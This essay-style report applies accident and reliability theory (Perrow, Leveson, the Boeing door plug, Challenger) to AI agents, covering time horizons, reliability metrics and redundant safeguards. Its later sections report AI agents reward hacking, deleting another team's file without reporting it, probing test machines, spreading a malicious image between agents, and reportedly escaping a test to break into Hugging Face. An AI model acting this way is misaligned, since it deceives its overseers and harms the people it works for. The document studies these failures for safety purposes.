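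The sailors also checked each other constantly. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable, and the crew must set four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people might listen as the settings were read out and repeated. By April 1987, one carrier, the *Enterprise*, had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, without a recorded error causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced staff estimated that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues converted this to a rate of about one in a million. That rate is compatible with the *Enterprise*'s record, since by the rule of three, a million settings without a loss rules out rates above three in a million.

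This performance took continual practice because almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw noticeably higher risks to the crew and equipment.

Dulac and colleagues deny that these organisations contradict Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. La Porte had written that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, which is the opposite of Perrow's kind of complexity. Carrier landings also have a relatively high accident rate compared with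 many other dangerous activities, so the researchers who called carriers reliable were using a generous standard.

There are other reasons not to generalise too far. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies covered particular units, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. Good habits can also lapse quickly. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, describes how a US Navy submarine crew stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation within hours, when sailors whose job was to question their commander failed to do so.

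AI developers can copy some of the carriers' practices, such as letting any employee halt a deployment without fear of punishment, but nobody has as much technical knowledge of a large model as those crews had of their ships.

### Nuclear weapons as a test case

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a favourable case for the high-reliability school, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and it had never set off a nuclear weapon by mistake. The high-reliability theory predicted that the military's records would show few serious close calls and prompt learning from each one, whereas Perrow's theory predicted that they would show strange combinations of events and safety measures that caused new problems.

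Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses once-classified archives to document a history of close calls. In one, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland in 1968. Its crew had been watching over the base's early-warning radar so that, if the base went silent, commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, a flight meant to guard against false alarms would have created convincing evidence of a Soviet attack.

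*Limits of safety*, Sagan's summary of the research, concludes that extra safety devices often introduce hidden ways for several things to fail together, that failures spread quickly through tightly coupled organisations, and that people with narrow interests to protect learn too little from near-accidents. *Machine Failing* describes another unlikely combination of events. In 1979, training data entered a missile-warning system just as a circuit in a ground station momentarily failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against an attack that didn't exist.

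This evidence favours Perrow's account of how trouble starts, but it doesn't show how often that trouble ends in disaster. In every close call, something stopped the accident, and we can't tell from the archives whether it would do so 99 times out of 100 or only half the time.

Critics also complain that nothing could refute Perrow's theory. It explains any accident in a complex, tightly coupled system, and if such a system has no accident, Perrow's defenders can say that it hasn't run for long enough or wasn't really tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues said that air traffic control wasn't tightly coupled, but they had independent grounds, since anyone can measure the distance between two aircraft. A fair test would rate many systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records, then check whether the complex, tightly coupled ones had more accidents for the same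 exposure.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that both schools pay too much attention to failures. In complex systems, accidents often happen when every part does what its designers intended. In 1999, NASA lost the *Mars Polar Lander*, probably because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told to make the software treat such a signal as a landing, so it turned off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. A backup copy of the software would not have helped, because it would have done the same thing.

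Leveson instead treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over how parts interact. Engineers using her method start with what must never happen, such as the engines stopping before touchdown. They then check that some person or device has the information and the power to prevent it. This method would have exposed the misleading light at Three Mile Island, because the operators had no direct measurement of the relief valve's position.

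This is more practical than counting interactions, because a system may have half a million pairs of parts but only a few dozen outcomes that its designers must prevent. A rule such as "the engines must not stop above the ground" applies whatever might stop them. But engineers still need something they can measure, as with the lift cable. A spacecraft can measure its height with radar, but AI developers have no equivalent.

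### How the Boeing bolts went missing

Ellen and Landry cited the Boeing door plug as a case of reasonable control procedures failing, even after two fatal 737 Max crashes had given Boeing every reason to improve them. Landry imagined that distracted workers were to blame. The official findings, in the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), describe a much longer history. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US air accidents.)

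A door plug is a panel that fills an unused emergency exit. Twelve stops keep it from moving outwards. It can come off only if it first slides up past them, which four bolts prevent. Boeing calculated that either of the two lower bolts alone would have been enough, as would the two upper bolts together.

All four bolts were in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, staff there recorded faults in five rivets near the door plug, which had to be opened to give a contractor access. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the steps for putting parts back and the inspections needed. A note on 17 September reminded staff to write this record before opening the plug. The only member of the door team who had opened such a plug before was on leave for the next two days.

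Somebody opened the plug on 18 September without writing the record. The next day, when nobody from the door team was on duty, somebody closed it and left out the bolts. An inspector checked the signatures for the rivet repair but had no document showing that anyone had touched the plug. Workers then covered the area with insulation. The NTSB never found out who had opened or closed the plug.

Boeing had struggled to keep records of removed parts for at least ten years. Its instructions for removals were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions. Boeing substantially revised them eleven times between 2013 and 2023, and the FAA accepted its corrective actions, but workers kept removing parts without the required paperwork. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton but did not connect any of them to these instructions.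 Boeing had also lost many workers after the two earlier crashes and during the pandemic, then hired people with no manufacturing experience to increase production again without properly assessing the risk.

The Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* reports that the plug gradually moved upwards over the aircraft's next 154 flights. A routine preflight inspection would not have revealed this. On 5 January 2024, the plug came off at about 14,830 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, descended and landed 14 minutes later. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

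### What the door plug is evidence for

The accident supports Ellen and Landry's general point that control can work most of the time and still fail badly. It is weak evidence for Landry's more ambitious argument that a control model will omit the factor that matters, because Boeing and the FAA already knew about the problem with removal records. In the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both.

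The door-plug failure wasn't much of a normal accident in Perrow's sense either, since the missing record, missing bolts and missing inspection followed one another in a simple order. John Downer, who studies the reliability of aircraft, found this simplicity the most worrying thing about it. Downer wrote in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that when a manufacturer is responsible for an airliner's failure, the cause is usually hidden in the uncertainties of experts' tests and models. Fastening bolts, by contrast, is one of the easiest parts of making an aircraft reliable.

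The optimists can fairly say that layers of safety helped save everyone on board. The oxygen masks worked, and the NTSB praised how the two pilots divided the work. But the two seats nearest the hole also happened to be empty. Nobody had planned that, so it doesn't count as a layer of safety. Downer thought somebody would probably have died if those seats had been occupied, or if the seatbelt sign had been off.

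The layers in the factory did much worse. OPB (2025) quotes Homendy as saying that such an accident happens only when "there are multiple system failures", but these failures were closely connected. Whoever opened the plug had to remove all four bolts, and because nobody recorded the removal, there was no list of steps for replacing them and no inspection afterwards. An assessor who counted four bolts and an inspection as five separate safeguards would have greatly overestimated the aircraft's safety. NTSB member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have caught this kind of error even with a proper record.

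Boeing and its supplier have since designed two extra catches that hold the plug even without the bolts, and workers can't install the wall panels until the catches are engaged. The bolts will hang from cords when someone removes them, so anyone can see they are not in place. In May 2025, Boeing was still working towards certification and expected to begin fitting the new design in 2026. This is the kind of remedy Leveson recommends, because safety no longer depends on somebody remembering to write a document.

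### When departures from the rules become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people gradually accept departures from safe practice that haven't yet hurt anyone, which she called the "normalisation of deviance". Her main case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. The designers had not intended the rings to suffer any damage. But each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers accepted the latest damage as a tolerable risk and judged the next flight by this new standard instead of the original one.

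A run of safe flights is weak evidence of safety, though their confidence was understandable. If the problem had given every flight a 1% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 79% chance that all 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last returned safely. Dulac and colleagues add that the backup ring in each joint made launching in cold weather seem safer than it was, but both rings in one joint failed.

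Boeing's trouble with removal records only partly fits Vaughan's description. Workers repeatedly removed parts without the paperwork, and usually nothing bad happened, but managers kept trying to correct the practice instead of accepting it. The NTSB could not assess Boeing's safety culture, partly because a long work stoppage prevented a wider survey of employees. An AI company would fit the description better if it let an agent skip human approval for one urgent job, saw no harm, and then dropped the approval requirement for all similar jobs.

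### AI systems that affect each other

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied Perrow's two properties to AI. They considered AI models complex enough already. Developers could check the result of each step in older translation programs, but a neural network does the whole job at once, with no intermediate results to check. They thought that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They also expected no deadly accidents soon, because each AI system was specialised for one task. The last two judgements are out of date now that general-purpose agents use tools, write and run code, and pass work to each other.

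They suggested that a language model able to operate a car's brakes and steering should ask the driver to confirm each action. This remedy is still useful because it loosens the coupling by giving the driver time to step in. It stops working if the requests come so often that the driver approves them without reading.

Gu and colleagues showed in *Agent Smith* (2024) how quickly misbehavior can spread between AI agents. They simulated up to a million agents that talked in pairs and shared images from their memories. They gave one agent an image designed to make it misbehave and pass the image on. The image affected almost all the agents within about 30 rounds of conversation. The agents were copies of the same model, so an image that worked on one worked on the rest.

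Whether such a problem spreads depends on how fast it passes between agents and how fast something corrects it. Suppose each affected agent passes the problem to an average of half an agent per round, while automatic checks repair 10% of the affected agents. The number affected then grows by 40% a round, and one affected agent becomes a million in about 41 rounds. If the checks repair 60% instead, the number shrinks by 10% a round and the problem dies out, even though the agents are just as numerous and complicated.

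In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise the same concern about whole societies. If essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, they may fail at the same time. But Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from a local failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. People might stop the failures from spreading, and a worldwide disaster may still leave survivors who can rebuild. Their paper offers a way to organise the argument but does not measure how likely any step is.

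### Telling dangerous complexity from size

An assessor can use the change in the number of incidents as a system grows to help judge whether its parts are failing separately or in combination. If a company doubles its number of AI agents and monthly incidents rise from 50 to 100, the agents are probably failing separately. If incidents rise to 200, the agents may be failing in pairs, because the number of pairs has roughly quadrupled. The comparison is fair only if the agents are still doing the same kind of work.

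The assessor can also compare how fast trouble spreads with how fast people respond, by introducing a harmless fault without warning and timing both. If an agent makes 100 payments a minute and staff take ten minutes to notice a problem, the agent will have made 1,000 payments by then. Holding every payment for an hour would fix this without making the agent any simpler.

The assessor should examine the instruments just as closely. At Three Mile Island, a light showed that a command to close a valve had been sent, but the operators needed to know whether the valve had actually closed. Similarly, an agent's message that it has deleted a file may not mean the file is gone, so the assessor should find out whether anything independently checks.

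An assessor can list everything each safeguard needs to work, then imagine removing one item at a time. At Renton, removing a single document would have disabled both the inspection and the instructions for replacing the bolts. A large system in which no single removal disables more than one safeguard may be safer than a small one in which every safeguard depends on the same document.

Past incidents and near misses also show how well people understand the system. If 48 of the last 50 had causes that the designers had already listed, the operators mostly know how the system behaves, even if it is large. If 20 of the 50 came from interactions that nobody had listed, there are probably many more to find. Boeing's history is a reason to check also how many of the known causes have come back after somebody reported them fixed.

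## Measuring whether AI systems become more reliable as they grow

Counting a system's interactions and safeguards can suggest where it might fail, but not whether larger, more capable AI models fail more often. Several groups have tried to measure that directly, and their results differ depending on what they count as a failure.

### Errors over many steps

People usually credit Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, with the argument that errors compound too quickly for language models to finish long jobs. A model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and each piece builds on the ones before. If every step has the same chance *e* of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance that a job of *n* steps succeeds is

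(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a system succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job almost never.

The formula leaves out repair. Programmers often make mistakes, but they run the program, see it crash and fix the faulty line. If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 95% of them, only 0.05% of its steps leave a lasting error, and the 100-step job succeeds 95% of the time.

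But the agent has to repair a larger share of its errors as jobs get longer. With the same 95% repair rate, a job of 10,000 steps would succeed less than 1% of the time, and the agent would have to repair 99.95% of its errors to get back to a 95% success rate. It also can't repair an error that it doesn't notice or can't undo, such as a payment to the wrong account.

### How long a task agents can finish

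METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

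Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that gets through Monday's work half the time will get through both Monday's and Tuesday's only a quarter of the time.

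The same formula gives the horizon at stricter standards. At 99% success it is about *T*/69, and each additional nine in the success rate divides it by roughly ten. If the model holds, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, more than three days of a skilled person's work, has a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99% and 2 minutes at 99.9%. Anyone who can accept only one failure in a thousand would therefore have to limit the agent to tasks that take a skilled person about two minutes.

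### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord's curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured figure was 0.25, which Ord thought was within the margin of error. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 50% horizons were generally four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate, which Ord's curve assumes, implies about three times.

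Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

in which the failure rate falls during the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

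For the same 27-hour horizon, a falling failure rate implies lower reliability on short tasks. With *k* = 0.6, the 99% horizon drops from 23 minutes to 84 seconds, and the 99.9% horizon from 2 minutes to less than 2 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The failure rate may appear to fall over time only because harder tasks tend to fail sooner and drop out of the average. Suppose every task has a constant chance of failure per hour, which is 1% for half of the tasks and 50% for the other half. Agents fail 25.5% of all tasks in the first hour. Many of the hard tasks are then gone, so the failure rate among the remaining tasks drops to 17% in the second hour and 11% in the third.

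Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't separate the two explanations, however precisely they are measured. A curve that seems to show a falling rate is also compatible with a constant or rising one. Repeating each task helps to separate them. If an agent succeeds half the time overall because it has an even chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second pattern. Zhao cites an analysis in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This helps an assessor because failures that cluster on certain tasks are easier to find and avoid.

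Another group used the repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and estimated that *k* is above 1, so the failure rate rises as a task goes on. But this conclusion assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open models by doubling the number of steps requested. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. So the failure rate per step isn't a fixed property of a model, and multiplying the success rates of short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

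### What a longer horizon is worth

A longer horizon should still mean fewer failures on short tasks, though how many fewer depends on the curve. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, moving from a 59-minute horizon to 27 hours cuts the chance of failing a ten-minute task from 11% to 0.4%. With *k* = 0.6, that chance falls from 21% to 3%. These figures are rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

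The horizon estimates are also rough. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, quotes a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, explains that the measure's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. An agent that stops and asks for help also gets the same score as one that deletes the customer's files. A time horizon mainly measures what an agent can do, but judging its safety requires knowing how it fails.

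### Four kinds of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. They studied practices in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and chose twelve metrics covering four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
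| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | Faulty tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Share of tasks with no violation; severity of violations |

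An agent has good calibration if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it is 80% confident about. It has good discrimination if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

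They score outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, and several readers spotted the mistake.

The main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Agents mostly coped with broken tools, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

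In the latest figures from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for reliability. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't yet cover the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since.

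Part of the contrast comes from the scales. Most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the best reliability figure is 58% better than the worst and the best accuracy figure is 76% better, a much smaller contrast. An agent can also look consistent by failing every time. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while one that solved half the tasks scored 0.55.

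The remaining inconsistency is large for an agent that runs unsupervised. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.83 for consistency of outcome, which means that two of its five runs at the same task, picked at random, will disagree about 11% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

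They also answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will automatically be reliable. An agent that is always right is consistent, but current agents are well short of that, and two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails on the same ten tasks, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, but this isn't possible if it fails on a different ten each day.

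### Rule-breaking and rare harm

The tracker's safety figures are better evidence for the optimists. The three least accurate agents broke at least one rule in 14% to 33% of tasks, compared with 1% to 6% for the four most accurate. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The overall safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity, so it can hide rare harm. One agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, yet its safety score rounds to a perfect 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because a good average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

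The tests are also far too small to measure the risk of disaster. Running each of the 191 tasks five times gives 955 runs, so even finding no violations would rule out only violation rates above about 0.3%, and repeats of the same task aren't independent trials.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

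error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 4. Hägele and colleagues define a model's "incoherence" as the share of its error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

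Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions getting longer reasoning.

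Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they became less consistent or changed little. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

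Higher incoherence doesn't mean more errors. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 30 to 3 and variance from 10 to 7, incoherence rises from 25% to 70% while total error falls by three quarters.

Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. Averaging several answers to the same question divided variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. With a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging four answers reduces the error from 5 to 2, but no number of answers can bring it below 1. Backup computers likewise help only if they don't all make the same mistake. But an agent acting in the world often can't take an average, because it can't send an email four times and keep the typical result.

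Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion goes further than their evidence because they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training goals were close to the intended ones. They accept that badly specified goals could dominate in other settings.

The measure can also mislead about rare failures. If a model does something harmful in a share *p* of identical runs, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so incoherence is 1 − *p*. A failure that happens once in a million runs therefore counts as almost entirely incoherent, even if the model carries out a careful plan in that run. By contrast, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's simulated security exercises. If we treat those runs as repeats of one task,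 its incoherence was 18%, so random behaviour can't explain most of those failures.

### How often current models cheat

Developers often train models by rewarding results that pass an automatic check, which can teach the models to pass the check without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

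| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

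The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and some of the most capable models cheat least. That is strong evidence against the idea that more capable models must cheat more. It doesn't show why the rates differ, and the companies with low rates may have worked harder to prevent cheating. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still behave better if it recognises a test. A model could also score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

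Rates of cheating differ widely between tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study of 22 models on 23 computer-security tasks, in which 37.1% of successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models appeared to solve 41.5% of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%. Of two similar earlier audits, one found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. The strictest instructions against cheating in the 2026 study reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own computers.

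Cheating rates measured on one agent may not hold for a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests one agent and then deploys hundreds that can read each other's work could see far more cheating than it found in testing.

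### Whether small failures predict large ones

All these rates are far above what anyone would accept for a catastrophe. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in a billion tasks, a figure borrowed from aviation. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% is eight million times higher. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because almost no cheating is catastrophic and most everyday tasks probably offer less opportunity to cheat than these scenarios do. But an agent that cheated in 0.8% of its tasks would meet the limit only if fewer than one cheat in eight million led to a catastrophe. No existing test measures how often cheating leads to one.

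Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning about more important work. Some evidence supports this view. InternetUA describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Vaid found that 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new task, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. Their goal was the same as in ordinary cheating, but they had the skill to do much more damage.

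Princeton's figures offer less support for judging severe failures from the number of minor ones. Across the 15 agents, those that broke rules less often tended to have milder violations, but the correlation is only about 0.3. Two agents that followed the rules in 97% of tasks had worse severity scores than two that followed them in 86% and 90%. Even this weak correlation is uncertain, because the severity scores of the most compliant agents depend on very few violations.

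User reports give some idea of how severe AI agents' failures are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misplaced file, so the true share of severe incidents is probably lower.

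None of those incidents was a catastrophe in the sense used here. Even if we treat the reports as a fair sample, the rule of three rules out only a share of catastrophes above about one in 1,200. In the earlier example of a system with 100 faults, a share of one in 1,000 gave a 10% chance of catastrophe.

A developer can learn more from small failures by recording their severity and cause for each version of a model. If a new version cuts minor incidents from 1,000 a month to 100 and severe ones from 30 to 3, the two kinds probably share causes, and further work on the minor ones should reduce both. If severe incidents stay at 30, the developer has fixed causes of minor incidents that don't lead to severe ones.

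## Testing whether safeguards fail together

No current AI model has a measured failure rate near one in a billion, so a developer who wants that much safety has to combine several imperfect safeguards. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, have a second model check its answers, and limit what the first model can access. If each safeguard misses one danger in a thousand and they fail independently, all three miss one in a billion. The combined failure rate could be thousands of times higher if they tend to fail together.

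### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem when computers ran on radio valves, which kept breaking. People told him that a bigger computer would be broken all the time. In 1956 he published an answer, which was to replace each logic gate (a part that turns simple inputs into an output) with three copies and use the majority output. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, tells this story in the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a July 2025 podcast interview.

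The formula given earlier for three computers, 3*p*² − 2*p*³, reduces a failure rate *p* of 1% to about 0.03%. A designer can then treat each group of three as a single gate and triple it again. Nine gates arranged this way fail about once in 3.8 million uses.

Repeating the step helps only if the parts are reliable enough to start with. If each copy fails 60% of the time, the majority fails 65% of the time, and another round raises that to 72%. With a perfect vote counter, repetition helps only if each copy fails less than 50% of the time.

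Real vote counters also break. Designers can triple the counters too, so that no single broken part spoils the result, but some pairs of broken parts still can. If each part fails with probability *p* and a block contains 100 such pairs, the block's probability of failing is about 100*p*², which is lower than *p* only when *p* is below 1%. Repeating the tripling lowers a failure probability of 0.5% to 0.25%, then 0.06%, then 0.004%, but raises one of 2% to 4%, then 16%.

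Sandberg believes that AI may have a similar threshold. He thought AI might cross it within a few years, which he called "both exhilarating and very scary", though he said nobody knows where the threshold is. He expects AI companies to push hard for reliability because unreliable agents can't finish long programming jobs. He thinks AI will matter little if it stays unreliable, but that reliable AI could transform the world and improve its own software. People might therefore not want reliability to rise too quickly. But they also need it for safety, since a model has to be safe reliably, and reliable AI monitors could alert people when another system goes wrong.

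The growth in AI agents' time horizons since then fits his expectation that reliability would improve. But it doesn't show that AI has crossed a threshold like von Neumann's, beyond which adding more copies and checkers would keep cutting the failure rate.

### When copies share a cause

Von Neumann's formula assumes that the copies fail independently of one another. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason a common-cause failure. For example, an aircraft with a triple backup system crashed in the 1980s because one kind of vibration affected all three parts.

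Suppose three copies of a safeguard decide by majority vote, each copy fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects every copy. The shared cause makes the vote fail 0.1% of the time. The other failures, at 0.9% per copy, make it fail about 0.02% of the time. The vote therefore fails about 0.12% of the time, about four times the 0.03% expected if all failures were independent.

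Using better parts makes the independence assumption more misleading:

| Failure rate of each copy | Three independent copies | Three copies sharing a tenth of failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 34 |
| 0.01% | 0.000003% | 0.001% | 334 |

Adding copies doesn't help much either. Five copies that each fail 1% of the time still fail together slightly more than 0.1% of the time, and so would a thousand copies. Repeated voting can remove independent failures but not shared ones.

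### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers had hoped to get independence by asking separate people to write the same program, a method called N-version programming. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of that hope. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later studied accidents in which nothing breaks.)

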